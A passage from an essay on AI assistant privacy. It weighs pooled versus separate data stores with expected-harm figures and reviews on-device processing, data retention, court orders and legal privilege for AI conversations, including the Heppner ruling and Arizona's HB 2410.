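| Assumption | Expected harm, five stores | Expected harm, pool at 1% | Pool's break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
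| Harm grows with K² | 0.052 | 0.25 | 0.21% |
| Harm grows with K | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Any exposure does the same harm | 0.049 | 0.01 | 4.9% |
| K², with a 0.2% chance of one failure that opens all five stores | 0.102 | 0.25 | 0.41% |
| K², with a 3% risk for each of the five stores | 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.67% |

Independence is probably the weakest of the original assumptions. If Maya can reset all five passwords from one email account, anyone who gets into that account can open all five stores. Even a 0.2% yearly chance of this raises the probability of total exposure from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 500. The pool then only has to be about two and a half times safer than each store.

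One well-guarded store may also be safer than five weak ones. If five small apps had a 3% risk each and a large company with a full-time security team had a 0.5% risk, the expected harm would be 0.168 for the apps and 0.125 for the pooled store. But the large company's risk would rise as its store grew, because more data would attract more capable attackers. The company could offset some of this by encrypting each domain with a different key, so that one failure exposed only part of the pool.

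The calculation also applies only if the pool replaces the five stores, and often it doesn't. Maya's bank and clinic keep their own records after she connects them to an assistant. If all five original stores remain and the pool adds a copy, expected harm on the K² assumption is about 0.30, and no improvement in the pool's security can bring it below the original 0.052. Pooling is then worthwhile only if the better advice justifies the added risk. These figures also leave out the provider's own access, since it can see an ordinary pool every day.

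### Keeping the data out of the holder's reach

The most direct protection against a provider is never to send it the data. When Apple's assistant handles a request on the phone itself, Apple has no conversation to use for advertising or give to a court. But the person with the phone can still read everything, and so can the police if she unlocks it for them. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people agree to unlock their phones when officers ask. Privacy International also expects companies to use the cloud to sync an assistant across several devices.

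For harder requests, the phone uses Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which, according to Apple, use the data only to answer and don't make it accessible to Apple's staff. Apple publishes the server software for outside researchers to inspect, and the phone sends data to a server only after verifying that it is running a published version. This is much better than a written promise, because Apple would have to make a change that outsiders could detect in order to break it. The protection still depends on Apple's hardware working as described, and it doesn't apply when the user sends a request to an outside service such as ChatGPT.

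Axios points out that this approach can limit how much history Apple keeps for personalisation. Meta's Incognito Chat, a temporary mode that Axios compares to Apple's system, has a similar drawback. If Maya mentioned her lithium in such a chat, Meta would store nothing, so the assistant could not warn her about a low-salt diet the following week. A portable context record on her phone could avoid this by supplying the relevant entries with each request. The provider would then process her data without accumulating it, though she could lose the record if she lost her phone and had no backup.

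Keeping conversations for less time reduces what a later watcher can find. If an assistant deleted conversations after 30 days, a demand for a user's data after three years of steady use would reach only about 3% of their conversations. *When your AI knows you better than anyone* suggests automatic deletion after three months.

The 2025 order showed the limit of this safeguard, because a court can stop deletion from the day it makes the order. OpenAI still makes an exception to deletion when it has a legal duty to keep data. According to Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts*, this exception also covers Temporary Chat, which otherwise deletes conversations within 30 days. The order did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers. Not storing a conversation therefore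 protects it from courts far better than planning to delete it.

Deletion can also fail for technical reasons. Bogen's team tested several assistants and found that some had only suppressed memories they appeared to delete, although one reader could not reproduce this with ChatGPT. Zweifel-Keegan adds in *A view from DC* that an assistant may store past remarks as strings of numbers that software can compare by meaning, and may keep separate logs of its hidden reasoning. If Maya deleted a chat about her diagnosis, the diagnosis could remain in both places.

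### Rules for whoever holds the data

A ban on secondary use would let a company use conversations to provide the assistant and for little else. Zweifel-Keegan describes a model law from the Consumer Federation of America, the People-First Chatbot Bill, which dozens of civil society groups have endorsed. It addresses secondary use of chats, advertising based on inferences, the sale or sharing of chat logs, and government access to them. Covering inferences is important because it would address the furniture and night-shift example, which Meta's topic exclusions don't cover. Zweifel-Keegan warns that a law written only around "inputs" and "outputs" could fail to cover the hidden logs.

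European purpose limitation already restricts many of these uses, and in its position on training the Irish regulator applies it before the data has spread. A clear ban would be easier to enforce than a five-factor test, because an inspector could ask whether any advertising system reads the assistant's memory. But a ban would not stop a thief or a partner who ignores the law, and a court order could override it unless the statute also limited court orders.

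A duty of loyalty goes further and requires the company to put the user's interests before its own, as doctors and lawyers must. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold intimate data as "information fiduciaries" with duties of this kind. Because a ban has to list forbidden uses in advance, it can miss some that a duty of loyalty would cover. If Maya's assistant had evidence that she was manic, a loyal company could not let it recommend a store card, whatever her privacy settings allowed.

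Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such a company also owe duties to shareholders, whose profits may depend on exploiting users' data. One reply is that companies must obey the law before they pursue profit, so a statutory duty to users would take priority. This answers the legal objection better than the practical one, because a company that earns most of its money from advertising would always have a reason to interpret loyalty narrowly, and Maya would rarely find out if it did. A duty of loyalty to Maya also wouldn't protect her sister, who isn't a customer.

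The remaining proposal is to give AI conversations a legal privilege, so that courts could not compel their disclosure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that they should have protection like that given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. His company would benefit, since it spends money resisting demands for users' chats, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. People tell assistants things they would otherwise tell a professional, and they may hold back if they fear their words could be used in court.

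American courts have mostly not accepted that conversations with AI assistants are privileged under existing law. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, used Anthropic's Claude to work out a defence, and FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose conversations to third parties, so Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Rakoff added that privilege requires a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client, and that no such relationship could exist with an AI platform.

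Later rulings are more mixed. Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* reports that federal courts in civil cases have protected AI-assisted documents that a party prepared for a lawsuit. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026), most of those cases involved people representing themselves or a state rule that expressly protects such material. These rulings could protect Maya's notes for a claim against her employer, but not months of earlier conversations about her mood.

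Rakoff also held that Heppner waived privilege over anything his lawyers had told him when he typed it into Claude. The same reasoning could put privilege at risk for people who let an integrating assistant read their whole mailbox, including emails from a lawyer. People do not normally lose privilege by using email, even though the provider holds their messages, so much would depend on whether a court treated the assistant like an email provider or like a third party to whom the user had disclosed the advice.

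A one-sentence provision in Arizona's *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have protected any communication with an AI that would have been privileged if the person had sought the advice from a human professional. Its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, wanted courts to work out the details case by case, News From The States reports. The bill reached the Senate, where a committee held it on 11 March 2026, according to BillTrack50.

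The wording fits an assistant with one job better than an integrating one. Maya's question about her lithium dose would be privileged, because a conversation about it with her doctor would be. A question about whether to resign before finding another job probably would not, since careers advisers have no such privilege. If she asked both in one message, because night shifts were making her ill, a judge would have to divide the message. A privilege would also need an exception for threats. Without one, it could have kept the Florida man's messages about his former girlfriend out of court. It would restrict only what courts can compel, so the provider could still read Maya's conversations and use them to choose advertisements.
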